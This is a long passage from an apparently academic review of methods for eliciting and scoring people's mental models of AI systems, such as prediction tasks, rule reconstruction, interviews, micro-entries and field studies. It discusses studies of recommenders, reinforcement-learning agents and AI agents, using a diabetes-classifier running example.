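Choosing the cases takes most of the work. If a researcher picks patients for the diabetes classifier at random, and the classifier is usually right, a nurse can predict its answers well by diagnosing the patients herself, without any idea of how it works. The researcher therefore needs some patients whom the classifier gets wrong, and some for whom people with different beliefs about the classifier would predict different answers. A patient with an extremely high glucose reading is little use, because nearly everybody will expect the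 answer "diabetic".

Users first watch the AI handle some practice cases, with whatever explanation the researcher wants to test. They then see new cases without the AI's output, and for each one they say what the AI will do, how sure they are and why. It is best to ask for the prediction before the reason, since users who have to justify themselves first may talk themselves into a different answer. It also helps to mention the AI in the question, as in "What will the classifier answer?", because "Is this patient diabetic?" invites users to make their own diagnosis.

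The researcher must also decide whether to reveal the AI's output after each prediction. Revealing it, as in After-Action Review for AI, lets the researcher see how people learn, but it also changes the mental model they use for later predictions.

In another version of the task, users predict when the AI will make a mistake. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists predicting failures, alongside predicting outputs, as a way to measure mental models. This version suits a nurse whose job is to catch the classifier's errors.

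The simplest score is the share of correct predictions. Random guessing gives about 50% when the AI has two possible outputs and 25% when it has four. A user who always gives the most common answer can score much higher, so researchers should calculate that score too.

### How two nurses can get the same score

Suppose a classifier labels patients diabetic if their glucose is above 130, except in the two hours after a usual mealtime, when the threshold is 180. Nurse A doesn't know that the time matters and expects "diabetic" for every reading above 130. Nurse B knows the rule but wrongly thinks the classifier also labels everyone over 65 diabetic. Wrong predictions are in bold.

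| Glucose | Time | Age | Classifier | Nurse A predicts | Nurse B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 11:00 | 40 | No | No | No |
| 160 | 11:00 | 52 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 210 | 13:30 | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 160 | 13:30 | 38 | No | **Yes** | No |
| 100 | 11:00 | 70 | No | No | **Yes** |
| 150 | 13:30 | 72 | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Both nurses predict the AI correctly for four of the six patients, but Nurse A's mental model is missing an element and Nurse B's includes an irrelevant one. An explanation of mealtimes would help Nurse A but not Nurse B. A colleague who answered "no" every time without reading the files would also score four out of six.

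The pattern of errors is more informative than the total. Only Nurse A predicts wrongly for the 38-year-old, and only Nurse B does for the 70-year-old. Both nurses are wrong about the 72-year-old, but for different reasons, so a researcher who had tested only that patient would have to ask the nurses why they answered as they did.

Researchers can also ask users directly about each input. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants finished all their predictions and then rated how relevant parchment colour, word count and year of creation were to the AI's decisions. Asking afterwards kept the question from influencing the predictions. A similar question about age would expose Nurse B's mistake straight away.

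### Teaching people how a music recommender works

A prediction question can also ask how a system will respond to something the user does. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) used such questions in *Tell Me More?* to find out whether ordinary people can learn how a recommender works. They built an internet radio called AuPair, which chose songs from a library of more than 36,000 and let listeners correct its choices. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on using it, and 30 of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including where it got its descriptions of artists and how it decided that two artists were similar.

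Participants then answered six questions. Each gave a goal, such as getting the station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. They also said how many of the four options they could rule out, which Kulesza and colleagues converted into a confidence value from 1 to 4. Correctness was 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one:

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

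The score runs from -24, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, to +24. It can rank a confident person above a more accurate one. A person who gets all six right with the lowest confidence scores 6, while someone who is completely certain every time but gets only four right scores 16 − 8 = 8. Kulesza and colleagues found nearly the same results when they repeated their analysis without the confidence values, so the weighting doesn't explain their findings.

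The people who had been taught how AuPair worked scored higher right after the lesson. Everyone then used the radio at home and answered the same questions again on the fifth day. The trained group still scored higher, and neither group's average had changed significantly. People apparently learned little about how AuPair worked by using it, though the untrained group came to feel better informed. Their confidence in their own account of the system rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the fifth, almost the same as the trained group's, which went from 5.6 to 5.3.

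That is a good result for short lessons, but the test may have favoured the trained group. The researchers chose what to teach by going through every action a user could take and describing how AuPair would respond, and the questions were about actions of that kind. The scores may therefore partly reflect memory of the lesson. They would be better evidence of a mental model if some questions had required users to infer something the lesson didn't state.

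It is less clear whether better scores led to a better radio station. A high score on the fifth day did not predict how satisfied people were with their playlists. People whose scores had improved were more likely to say that correcting AuPair had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that rating. Improvement is also an unreliable measure of learning, because someone who guessed unluckily on the first day will tend to score higher on the fifth even if she has learned nothing.

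### What people describe and what they predict

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, collected both predictions and written accounts from 124 university students, none of whom was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI. The students watched an AI play a simple strategy game in which a tank repeatedly chooses one of four targets, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damage to its own side. The AI had learned through reinforcement learning. It tried actions over 30,000 games and came to favour those that led to more points.

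One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the AI's calculations. A third saw bars showing the AI's predicted gain or loss in points from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected the AI to attack and wrote down why, before seeing what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described the AI's method in their own words.

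The researchers marked these descriptions out of 100, with small bonuses and deductions. A participant got 25 points for each of four ideas: that the AI acts consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither.

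The group that predicted best changed from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. On three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with none predicted best. Anderson and colleagues think the people with both explanations had too much to take in, and some participants complained of this. On four other decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly. Averaging over all 14 decisions would have hidden most of these differences.

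Some of the mismatch may come from the marking scheme, whose four ideas were what the designers *wanted* the AI to do. At the sixth decision, one participant who had seen both explanations reasoned that the AI attacks enemies with more health, and predicted wrongly. Another, who had seen no explanations, picked the enemy with the least health and was right. Yet participants earned marks in the written account for saying that the AI prefers targets with more health. That may well be true of the AI in general, but the reference model clearly needed some checking too.

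The most useful decisions were those on which the AI behaved strangely. It ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city, because none of the six types of reward it had learned from was for damaging tanks. Most people expected it to save the city. People who had seen the reward bars did better on these decisions, though many still got the hardest ones wrong.

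The written reasons also show that some participants predicted correctly while reasoning little about the AI. One wrote, "I'll attack the enemy, not my ally", which describes what a sensible player would do. Someone who reasons this way will predict a sensible AI very well but struggle when it does something odd. Others, mostly people who had seen the reward bars, tried to imagine what the next explanation would look like and predicted the action from that. This is closer to reasoning about the AI, but it did not reliably make them more accurate.

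### Giving credit for near misses

Right-or-wrong scoring treats every mistake alike. Suppose a game-playing AI rates two moves almost equally and picks one. A user who predicted the other understands the AI better than a user who predicted a blunder, but both score zero.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper, tried out a finer measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed the year before. It needs an AI that puts a value on each possible action. Here the AI was playing an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, and the value of a square was its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, in percentage points:

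prediction error = | value of the AI's chosen square − value of the square the user predicted |

If the AI's square is worth 40, a user who expected a square worth 34 has an error of 6, and one who expected a square worth -30 has an error of 70.

The researchers had 69 people make 17 predictions using one of two versions of the AI's explanations. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the versions on one prediction, while the new measure showed a difference on six. The revised version included a list of the AI's top five moves from the previous turn. On three of the six predictions, the game was still going the same way, so a move from the old list was a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who relied on the list did worse, which an average over the whole session could have hidden.

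Hamid and colleagues also grouped people by how they approach technology, using a questionnaire about traits such as risk aversion and confidence with computers. On one prediction, the revised explanations had opposite effects on people with different approaches. Women also had smaller errors than men with both versions, a difference that did not show up when predictions were scored only as right or wrong. These findings are worth following up, but with 17 predictions, two versions and several ways of dividing only 69 people, some differences will appear by chance. In a new study, researchers should name the predictions and groups they expect to differ before collecting data.

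The measure also rewards skill at the game, and finer scoring can't fix this. It scores a predicted move by how highly the AI rates it, so a strong player who simply picks the best move will have small errors when predicting a strong AI, whatever she believes about how it works. The nearest equivalent for the diabetes classifier would be to ask a nurse what risk it will give each patient and count how many percentage points she is off. That would distinguish a nurse who is wrong about a borderline patient from one who is wrong about an obvious one, but a nurse who knows a lot about diabetes would still score well without knowing much about the AI.

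### First impressions

The behaviour users see first from an AI can affect the mental model they form of it. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) showed this with an AI that searched cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as not using pineapple more than three days a week. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Another rule screened out inattentive participants, leaving 110 for the analysis. About half saw the AI's strengths first, and the rest saw its weaknesses first. Only some participants in each group saw explanations.

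People who saw the AI's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than people who saw its weaknesses first, probably from relying on the AI too much. The group that saw weaknesses first later underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at. Poor memory is unlikely to explain this, because they had seen those strengths more recently than the other group had. The difference in mistakes is easier to explain in other ways, since the rules that exposed weaknesses needed more checking by hand and people who reached them last may have been tired. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the differences between people.

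After the task, participants also made 12 predictions about whether the AI would match a video frame to a search. They got 60% right on average, with or without explanations, and the order made no significant difference. Seeing explanations made them more confident in their predictions, which Nourani and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

It is tempting to conclude that the explanations taught people nothing, but 12 yes-or-no questions are too few to say much about individuals. If every participant had exactly the same 60% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of

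√(0.6 × 0.4 / 12) = 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The real figures were 13 points with explanations and 15 without, so luck could account for nearly all the variation. Somebody who got nine right may have had no better mental model than somebody who got six. With 48 questions, luck would contribute only about 7 points, though few people would answer 48 questions with much care.

A prediction study should control the order of the practice cases. If one explanation appears with early successes and another with early failures, the researcher could be comparing first impressions instead of explanations. Randomizing the order separately for each participant is an easy solution.

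### Feeling informed and being right

Some researchers test understanding by having people recognise a correct description. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) did this online with 293 people, mostly students. Participants looked at screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Some got a short text on how the app arrived at its output, some got a graph with the same information, and some got neither. Participants then rated how well they understood each app and chose the best of four descriptions of how it worked.

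People were right about 72% of the time. Those who had read the text did 13 percentage points better than those who had seen the graph, and 24 points better than those who had seen neither. The graph's advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant. People also felt they understood more with the text than with the graph, but neither made them feel significantly better informed than no explanation did.

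The correlation between how much people thought they understood and whether they chose correctly was only 0.13, which is a strong reason not to replace a test with self-ratings. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because each person chose only two descriptions and a quarter of pure guesses among four options will be right, and that much chance weakens any correlation.

The text may also have had an unfair advantage, because the answers were sentences too. Somebody who had just read a sentence about the forecast's margin of error could recognise the idea in another sentence without understanding it, while people who had seen the graph had to put it into words first. A prediction question would have been fairer, because people who had understood either the text or the graph should have been able to answer it. The weather scenario involved a friend's lemon tree that would not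 survive a night at 0 degrees or below. Hein and colleagues could have shown a forecast of 2 degrees and asked whether a frost was possible within the app's margin of error.

### Having users rebuild the AI's rules

In their 2020 paper, Schrills and Franke sketched a test in which users put together the AI's rules themselves. The test is meant to show which of a user's beliefs is wrong.

The researcher first builds a mock-up AI that follows a few known rules. That leaves no doubt about the reference model, and the researcher can plant a fault on purpose, such as one that insufficient training data might cause. Participants then look at a series of patients, with their symptoms and the mock-up's classification. After a set number of patients, they choose the parts of each rule from lists:

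- The relevance clause says when the rule applies, for example when blood glucose is above a certain level.
- The satisfaction clause says what else must be true, for example that the patient has fatigue.
- The effect says whether meeting both clauses makes the classification "diabetic" more or less likely.

The format comes from tutoring software that checks students' work against sets of small rules. The researcher scores the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct relations between elements. In the six-patient example, Nurse A would leave out any rule about mealtimes and Nurse B would probably add one about age, so the researcher could see the difference between them despite their equal scores. The format can also express conditions that apply only in combination, which are difficult to draw in a concept map or a fuzzy cognitive map. Lucky guesses are also less likely, because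 ten options for each of two clauses and two for the effect give 200 possible rules.

The lists reveal part of the answer, as a supplied list of concepts does in a concept map. Scoring the relations would also need care. Suppose the real rule applies to patients with high glucose and requires fatigue, and a user chooses a rule that applies to patients with fatigue and requires high glucose. Her rule has the clauses the wrong way round but picks out exactly the same patients, so it would never lead her to a wrong prediction. Marking it as an error would penalise her for a difference she could not have observed.

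Schrills and Franke propose the test but report no results, and their group's later work has taken a different approach. Schrills's (2025) dissertation at the University of Lübeck, *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, presents four studies, on contact-tracing apps, automated insulin delivery, pattern recognition and AI-assisted diagnosis. It centres on a questionnaire about how far people feel aware of what a system does with information, and lists no rule-choosing test among the four studies. The questionnaire is useful for studying people's experience of AI, but it can't show whether their beliefs are correct. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) offers a theoretical framework for designing and evaluating shared work between people and AI, and leaves its validation to future studies.

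The rule-choosing test would be fairly easy to try, since the mock-up could be a simple script. Participants could predict the mock-up's output for a dozen new patients, then see the lists and choose their rules. The researcher could apply each person's rules to the same patients and compare the results with that person's predictions, including the wrong ones. She would also have to ask which rule takes priority when two conflict, because "more likely" and "less likely" don't always determine the answer. If Nurse B's rules gave "diabetic" for the same older patients she had got wrong, that would be good evidence that the rules reflected her own thinking.

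## Following mental models while people use a system

Most of the studies described so far examined people in a single session. An interview at the end records what someone believes after an hour or so with the system. By then she may have forgotten the ideas she tried and dropped, and she hasn't yet had the unusual experiences that come with ordinary use and might change her mind. Kulesza and colleagues improved on this in their radio study by testing listeners on the first day and again on the fifth. But two tests can only show that a belief changed between them, not when or why.

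Field studies deal with part of this problem by letting people use a system for their own purposes over days or weeks. Repeated elicitation deals with another part, because a researcher who asks every week can connect a new belief to something that happened that week. The drawback is that every interview gives the participant another reason to think about the system.

### Six weeks outside the manager's office

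In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed office workers for six weeks as they used a system that estimated whether it was a good moment to interrupt their managers. For three months beforehand, the system had prompted each manager once an hour to report how interruptible they were. It learned from the answers which signals went with being busy, such as typing, open windows on the computer or the sound of talking. A screen outside each manager's office then showed the current estimate as a colour between red and green.

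The participants worked in a university's human resources department and knew nothing about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed eight people who reported to the four managers, once before the screens went up and then four times afterward, about a week apart. They asked what the system could sense, which signals mattered most, how it combined them, and how this matched what the person had seen that week.

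Participants' beliefs about the signals changed a good deal. Many at first wrongly thought that the system read the manager's calendar. Over the weeks, participants named fewer signals, but the average number of correct ones barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. They had become better at ruling out signals without learning much about which ones the system used.

Participants did not always have good reasons for ruling out signals. One correctly decided that the system had no cameras, but because cameras would be "too Big Brother", which is a view about what is acceptable in an office rather than evidence about the system. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, noticed that the screen didn't change, and concluded that the system ignored sound. Her test was sensible, but her conclusion was wrong. A score based on correct signals would reward the first participant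 and penalise the second.

Beliefs about how the system turned signals into a colour were much more persistent. Tullio and colleagues found four types of belief, and people mostly kept to the same one throughout.

| How the person thought the system worked | People |
|---|---|
| It goes through fixed rules, such as "if there are voices, show red" | 2 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |
| It recognises what the manager is doing and looks up how important that is | 2 |
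| It compares the current activity with past patterns or averages | 3 |

The last type was the closest to the truth. The participant who thought the manager set the colour by hand had no visible evidence for this, but kept believing it through every mismatch. When the interviewer asked why the screen would show red while the manager was free, the participant suggested that the manager had finished her work and not yet pressed the key. The participant's screen even listed the signals behind each estimate, but the participant took the list as the manager's justification for the colour she had chosen.

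### Stable beliefs or consistent answers?

Tullio and colleagues regard this stability as a sign that their interviews were reliable, since people had to describe the whole system again each time. But the interviews may have caused some of the stability. Someone who explains her theory to a researcher one week will probably remember it the next, and may not want to contradict herself. The participants also rarely discussed the screens with each other, in some cases because they thought it would be "cheating", so they did not hear the rival theories that coworkers normally pass on.

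The people using the display had little need for a better theory. They filled in 43 short questionnaires at the screens, and said in only nine that they had relied on the display to decide whether to interrupt. A nurse whose patients depend on the diabetes classifier would have more reason to revise a bad theory.

The mental models would also have looked less stable if the same interviews had been coded with finer categories. One participant added a "confused" state to explain a screen that kept changing colour, but this change of belief was too small to move the participant into another of the four types.

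The lists of signals on some of the screens seemed to help very little. People who saw them were no better than the others at naming what the system sensed, and they had usually forgotten any newly learned signal except sound by the next interview. This doesn't show that such explanations don't work, because only four people saw the lists, and they worked in a different building, for different managers, from the four who didn't. Even a clear difference between the groups could have come from the managers' habits. Field studies often have this weakness because researchers can't rearrange workplaces to isolate a single cause.

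### Short notes during use

Weekly interviews are too infrequent to capture beliefs that last only minutes. In *Micro-entries* (2020), Block and Ragan propose that people write short notes while they work. A panel at the edge of the screen prompts them to describe what pattern they have noticed and how they would explain it. They can edit a note when they change their minds, and the software saves the time and wording of every version. Block and Ragan also suggest recording what the system was showing at that moment.

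They didn't try the method on real participants. They illustrate it with an invented user called Shelly, who is looking for weaknesses in an AI that classifies images. A visualisation tool shows her which visual features the AI has learned, and she is puzzled by the class "tench". Some of her notes, in shortened form, look like this:

| Minute | What Shelly notices | How she explains it |
|---|---|---|
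| 14 | She can't tell whether tench are people or fish | Fingers and faces appear alongside things that look like eels |
| 15 | Tench seem to be fish | Similar classes include barracuda and sturgeon |
| 17 | Some layers of the AI respond mainly to faces | The fish may have markings that look like faces |
| 20 | The AI uses people and fingers to recognise tench | The photos may show people holding up a fish they have caught |

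An interview at the end would probably record only the last row. The notes also preserve Shelly's theory about markings, which is useful because another user might get stuck on it. Real notes would be messier, and Block and Ragan acknowledge that Shelly reaches her conclusions faster than a real user would.

Micro-entries are based partly on microgenetic studies, in which psychologists frequently test people, often children, while they are learning something. Those studies assume that the testing doesn't affect the learning. Block and Ragan deliberately drop this assumption because they want writing the notes to make people reflect and so understand the system better. They also recommend telling participants that their role is to understand it. The notes, like spoken explanations, are therefore a poor guide to what people would have believed without them.

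Block and Ragan acknowledge that users may make up a reason because the panel prompts them for one, and that a badly timed prompt can interrupt a useful train of thought. The list of notes is also a memory aid that ordinary users don't have. The size of these effects is unknown because the method has not yet been compared with any other.

In a simple comparison, a researcher could randomly assign people to write notes every few minutes, at the end of each day, or never, then give everyone the same prediction task after a week. If the frequent writers predicted the AI's behavior much better, the researcher should present their notes as a record of how people learn with the help of note-taking, not as a record of normal use.

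### Interviews with people who use agents

Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, has so far relied heavily on interviews. Brachman and colleagues studied an agentic chatbot with 24 people from a large international technology company, according to the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025). They looked at what users knew about the chatbot and what they wanted to know. The second question is useful because it reveals gaps that users are aware of, though it misses false beliefs they are sure of, since they have no reason to ask about those.

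For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with tools in which several AI agents work together. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included a walk through a tool the person used. The researchers then mapped each person's ideas from the transcript. People most often described the agents as a team of specialists, such as a product manager and an engineer. Others described them as human-like characters, as software components, or as a way to divide a big task into small ones. Participants also reported that agents passed errors on to each other and sometimes got stuck in pointless loops.

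Naik and colleagues illustrate four analogies: a team of experts, a construction site, a business with a front and a back office, and a personal shopper. The last three came from the same participant. One person can evidently hold several pictures of the same kind of system, as Gentner's work on evaporation would suggest. The interview can't show which of the three, if any, this participant has in mind when an agent gets stuck. Naik and colleagues describe mental models as dynamic and evolving, but they interviewed each person only once.

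In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) elicited beliefs less directly. They asked 16 professionals at their own institution to choose a project that would take a few months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. Participants wrote the briefs in varying order, with 20 minutes for each, and then explained their choices in an interview.

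Briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for human colleagues. People gave human colleagues a general direction and room to explore (a "compass"). With the AI, they specified its outputs in detail, listed approved sources, and set points at which it had to stop and ask ("railway tracks"). One designer expected that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead" and told it to report every day.

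Writing a brief is closer to real use than answering questions about AI, and the human version provides a sensible baseline. But the length of a brief is hard to interpret, because participants thought both that AI takes instructions too literally and that it can read any amount of text without getting tired or offended, and either belief would make a brief longer. Nobody gave the briefs to an AI, so the study doesn't show how people would have changed them after seeing the results.

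These samples are also unusual. Naik and colleagues first invited 18 people from outside Microsoft and got one reply, which they excluded. Petridis and colleagues chose experienced users because they expected everyone else to run into the same problems later. This is plausible for some problems, but people who enjoy experimenting with agents are likely to have noticed failures that a casual user never sees. Petridis and colleagues' participants also had little reason to think about the price of computing, which probably encouraged them to think of an AI's time as free.

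### What agents do out of sight

A nurse sees all of the diabetes classifier's output, but someone who uses an agent sees much less of what it does, because it may open dozens of files and websites before it reports back. Sanchez and colleagues list this limited visibility among the reasons agents may make mental models harder to form and elicit. Users now need beliefs about what the agent can open, where it sends information and when it will stop to ask.

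Their example of the user who thinks a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore shows why ordinary use may not correct such beliefs. The agent may have no reason to open those files for weeks, which seems to confirm her belief. When it does open one, she may not notice. An open-ended question about the agent can fail to reveal the belief, as a diagram can.

It would be better to ask her directly which files the agent could open, then check. A researcher could put a made-up password in an ignored file, give the agent a task that requires it, and log which files it opens. If the agent opens the file, her belief is false. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because an agent that can read a file might not open it every time.

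Checks like this matter because field researchers usually have no reference model for a commercial product. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found that 21 people held four different models of how the ecosystems around chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini work, and warns that these models guide decisions about privacy. Researchers can't tell which of those decisions rest on a mistake unless they know where the data goes. Tullio and colleagues had built the system they studied, but even they had to simplify it, so their screens showed only signals that people could understand. For one manager, a model limited to those signals was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full model.

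Agents may also behave differently in the same situation. Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, points out that this makes it harder for users to learn from repeated experience. It also complicates prediction tasks. Suppose an agent asks for permission before deleting files in eight out of ten identical runs. If p is the share of runs in which it asks, then even a user who knows p exactly can't expect to do better than this:

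best expected share of correct predictions = max(p, 1 − p) = 80%

If an agent asks first in 80% of runs, a user who knows that it usually asks and a user who wrongly thinks that it always asks will both predict "it will ask" every time, and both will be right 80% of the time. The second user is more likely to leave the agent running overnight with her only copy of a document. Asking "In how many of ten runs would it ask first?" separates the two users, provided that the researcher has run the task often enough to know the answer.

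### After an update

Updates add a further difficulty because they can suddenly make a correct belief false. In Hoefer's words, the user may be dealing with different "brains" in the same old "skin". Tullio and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping their system from learning once the screens were up, which researchers who study commercial agents can't do.

Suppose a nurse holds five beliefs about the diabetes classifier. Four are correct, including her belief that it takes mealtimes into account. The hospital then installs a new version that ignores the time of day. The table gives the share of her beliefs that are correct for each version, depending on whether she notices the change.

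| Interview | Compared with the old version | Compared with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 60% |
| After the update, if she hasn't noticed | 80% | 60% |
| After the update, if she has noticed | 60% | 80% |

If a researcher compares each interview only with the version in use at the time, the nurse's score will fall from 80% to 60% if she hasn't noticed the change, and the researcher may think she has forgotten something. If she has noticed it, her score will stay at 80% and she will seem to have learned nothing. Comparing both interviews with both versions avoids these mistakes. The researcher needs to record the version and save a set of test cases with the old system's outputs, since the old version may no longer be available.

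It is less clear which of a user's beliefs will survive an update, because none of these studies followed the same people through one. The office study suggests that a person's overall picture of a system lasts longer than her beliefs about its inputs, but the system in that study never changed. Hoefer cites work by Moran on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, whose users learned early that the assistants could do little and didn't try more ambitious requests after the assistants improved.

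Low expectations may be especially durable because they stop people from making requests that would disprove them. Hoefer saw something similar when 18 people tried a calendar that used AI to turn spoken accounts of their day into entries. The calendar could follow long, disorderly stories, but some participants spoke in short, stiff phrases because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcripts. The computer science students were the most cautious. Some people relaxed as they went on, and a few tested the calendar with silly commands, so these habits can change once people experiment.

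Petridis and colleagues expect that people may move from railway tracks to a compass as they come to trust an AI, much as managers give new employees more freedom over time. They call their results a snapshot and ask for studies that follow the same users over time. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cites a review by Bodamer and colleagues that makes a similar request. Such studies will have to separate the effects of AI updates and user experience, because a user who writes shorter briefs in June than in January has had both a better AI and five months of practice.

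One solution is to give the update to a randomly chosen half of the users a month early and interview everybody before and after. This would work for a hospital's own classifier, but few outside researchers can delay an update to a commercial agent. Researchers would also have to track who leaves. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) names dropout as a practical problem of long controlled studies. If the users most confused by an update stop using the agent, the remaining users will seem to have adapted well.

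## Whether the methods agree and what each one costs

If different methods give different pictures of the same person's mental model, a researcher who interviews users in January and has them draw diagrams in June can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from a change in their beliefs or from the change in method. Most of the direct evidence on whether methods agree comes from older research on driving, aircraft electronics and simulated control tasks rather than AI, and it is not very reassuring.

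### The same drivers, measured three ways

In *Mental Model Assessments*, Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001) had 36 people rate how closely each pair of twenty driving terms was related, draw a concept map of the same terms, and sort them on cards. The researchers used Pathfinder to turn the ratings into a network. Pathfinder drops the direct link between two terms when a route through other terms is shorter. For example, if a nurse's ratings put glucose and meals 1 unit apart, meals and time of day 1 apart, and glucose and time of day 3 apart, Pathfinder drops only the link between glucose and time of day, because the route through meals is shorter.

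The three methods showed "very low convergence" within the same person. On average, different people's results on the same method, such as concept mapping, were more alike than one person's results on different methods, such as concept mapping and card sorting. *Measures for explainable AI* cites this study as evidence that methods can converge, but the study found nearly the opposite.

Some of the disagreement may come from the formats. Imagine a driver whose mental model never changes. She sorts the twenty cards into five piles of four. In her concept map she joins the four terms of each pile in a chain, then adds four links to connect the chains. Nothing in the map contradicts the piles. Of the 190 possible pairs of terms, 30 share a pile, 19 have a link, and 15 have both. The correlation between the two records is

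r = (190 × 15 − 30 × 19) / √(30 × 160 × 19 × 171) = 0.58

where 160 and 171 are the numbers of pairs without a shared pile and without a link. So the correlation falls well short of 1 even though both records come from one stable mental model. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than it looks. It is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to compare a card-sorting study with a concept-mapping study.

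The order of the methods also affected the results, which Evans and colleagues could detect because they randomly assigned people to the six possible orders. Perhaps rating all 190 pairs made some people notice relations that they then drew. Researchers who want to compare methods should vary the order in the same way. If they mainly want to know what users believed beforehand, it makes more sense to start with the method that supplies the fewest ideas.

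### Which methods predict performance

Methods can also be judged by how well they predict what people do. In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) compared interviews, relatedness ratings, diagramming and think-aloud by this standard. Three of the four predicted performance, and two of those each improved the prediction when added to the other.

The comparison belonged to a research programme on avionics troubleshooting (finding faults in aircraft electronics). Cooke, Rowe and colleagues explain in *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge* that the programme was meant to help computer tutors work out what a student doesn't know and decide what to teach next. A tutor can't interview the student after every exercise, so Rowe and colleagues (1996), in *Toward an Online Knowledge Assessment Methodology*, also looked for signs of knowledge in the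 sequences of actions people took while troubleshooting. Pathfinder analyses of these sequences distinguished high performers from low ones and identified points where teaching might help. The 1996 paper also reports that three measures of knowledge predicted performance, but this may well be the earlier result published again rather than a replication.

The avionics work supports elicitation by showing that what people express about a system can be related to how well they work on it. But finding a fault in a circuit requires knowing how the parts connect, while a nurse can do well with the diabetes classifier by relying on her medical training. Her performance is therefore probably weaker evidence of her mental model.

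Results for other tasks are less encouraging. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who produced better diagrams did not do better on a prediction task. Similarly, in Anderson and colleagues' strategy-game study, the group that wrote the best descriptions of the AI did not consistently predict it best.

### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

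People can also become good at handling a system while remaining bad at explaining it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled simulated systems on a computer and then answered written questions about them. Practice improved their control of the systems but not their answers, and verbal instruction did the reverse. Dienes and Berry (1997) review other examples, such as people learning to tell which items fit an artificial grammar without being able to state fully any rules they are using.

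Berry and Broadbent ran two more experiments in 1988 to test when skill and stated knowledge go together. A crucial factor was salience, or how obvious the link was between what people decided and what they did. If something similar applies to AI, a classifier that answers as soon as a nurse enters a reading should be easier to describe than a recommender whose suggestions shift gradually over two weeks of viewing.

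The 1984 experiments had also produced some negative correlations, with better controllers giving worse answers. Many psychologists took this as a sign of two separate kinds of learning, one that people can put into words and one that they can't. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, offered the simpler explanation that good controllers give worse answers because they see less of the system.

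Suppose a simulated factory has 12 possible levels of staffing and 12 of output, which makes 144 combinations. A manager who quickly reaches the target output and stays there will see only a handful of them. A less skilled manager, who swings between too much output and too little, will see far more and so can answer more questions about what happens in each.

Two accurate methods can disagree because they cover different cases. A nurse who uses a classifier only in a morning clinic may predict its output very well for morning patients and have no idea what it does after lunch. If the prediction task uses morning patients and the interview covers the whole day, the two methods will disagree about how well the nurse understands the classifier.

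### Interpreting a disagreement

Another nurse might leave meals out of her diagram but correctly predict that the classifier will answer "no" for patients with high readings just after lunch. One of the methods may have failed, either because she forgot to draw meals or because she predicted correctly by diagnosing the patients herself without thinking about the classifier. Or both methods may be right, with the diagram recording what she can state and the prediction task recording something she has picked up from experience. A researcher should repair or drop a faulty method, but needs both methods if each captures a different part of her knowledge.

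Repeating each method is a good way to start, because a method that doesn't agree with itself can't agree closely with another. If random error is the only thing keeping two methods apart, the correlation to expect between them is

expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the correlation between two rounds of the same method. If that is 0.5 for diagrams and 0.6 for predictions, the two methods should correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be no cause for concern. The two rounds should be close together, because the nurse's beliefs may change in the meantime, though she is then more likely to remember her earlier answers.

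Rowe and Cooke found that two measures were independently predictive. This supports the view that the measures capture different parts of a person's knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because two imprecise measures of the same knowledge can also each improve a prediction.

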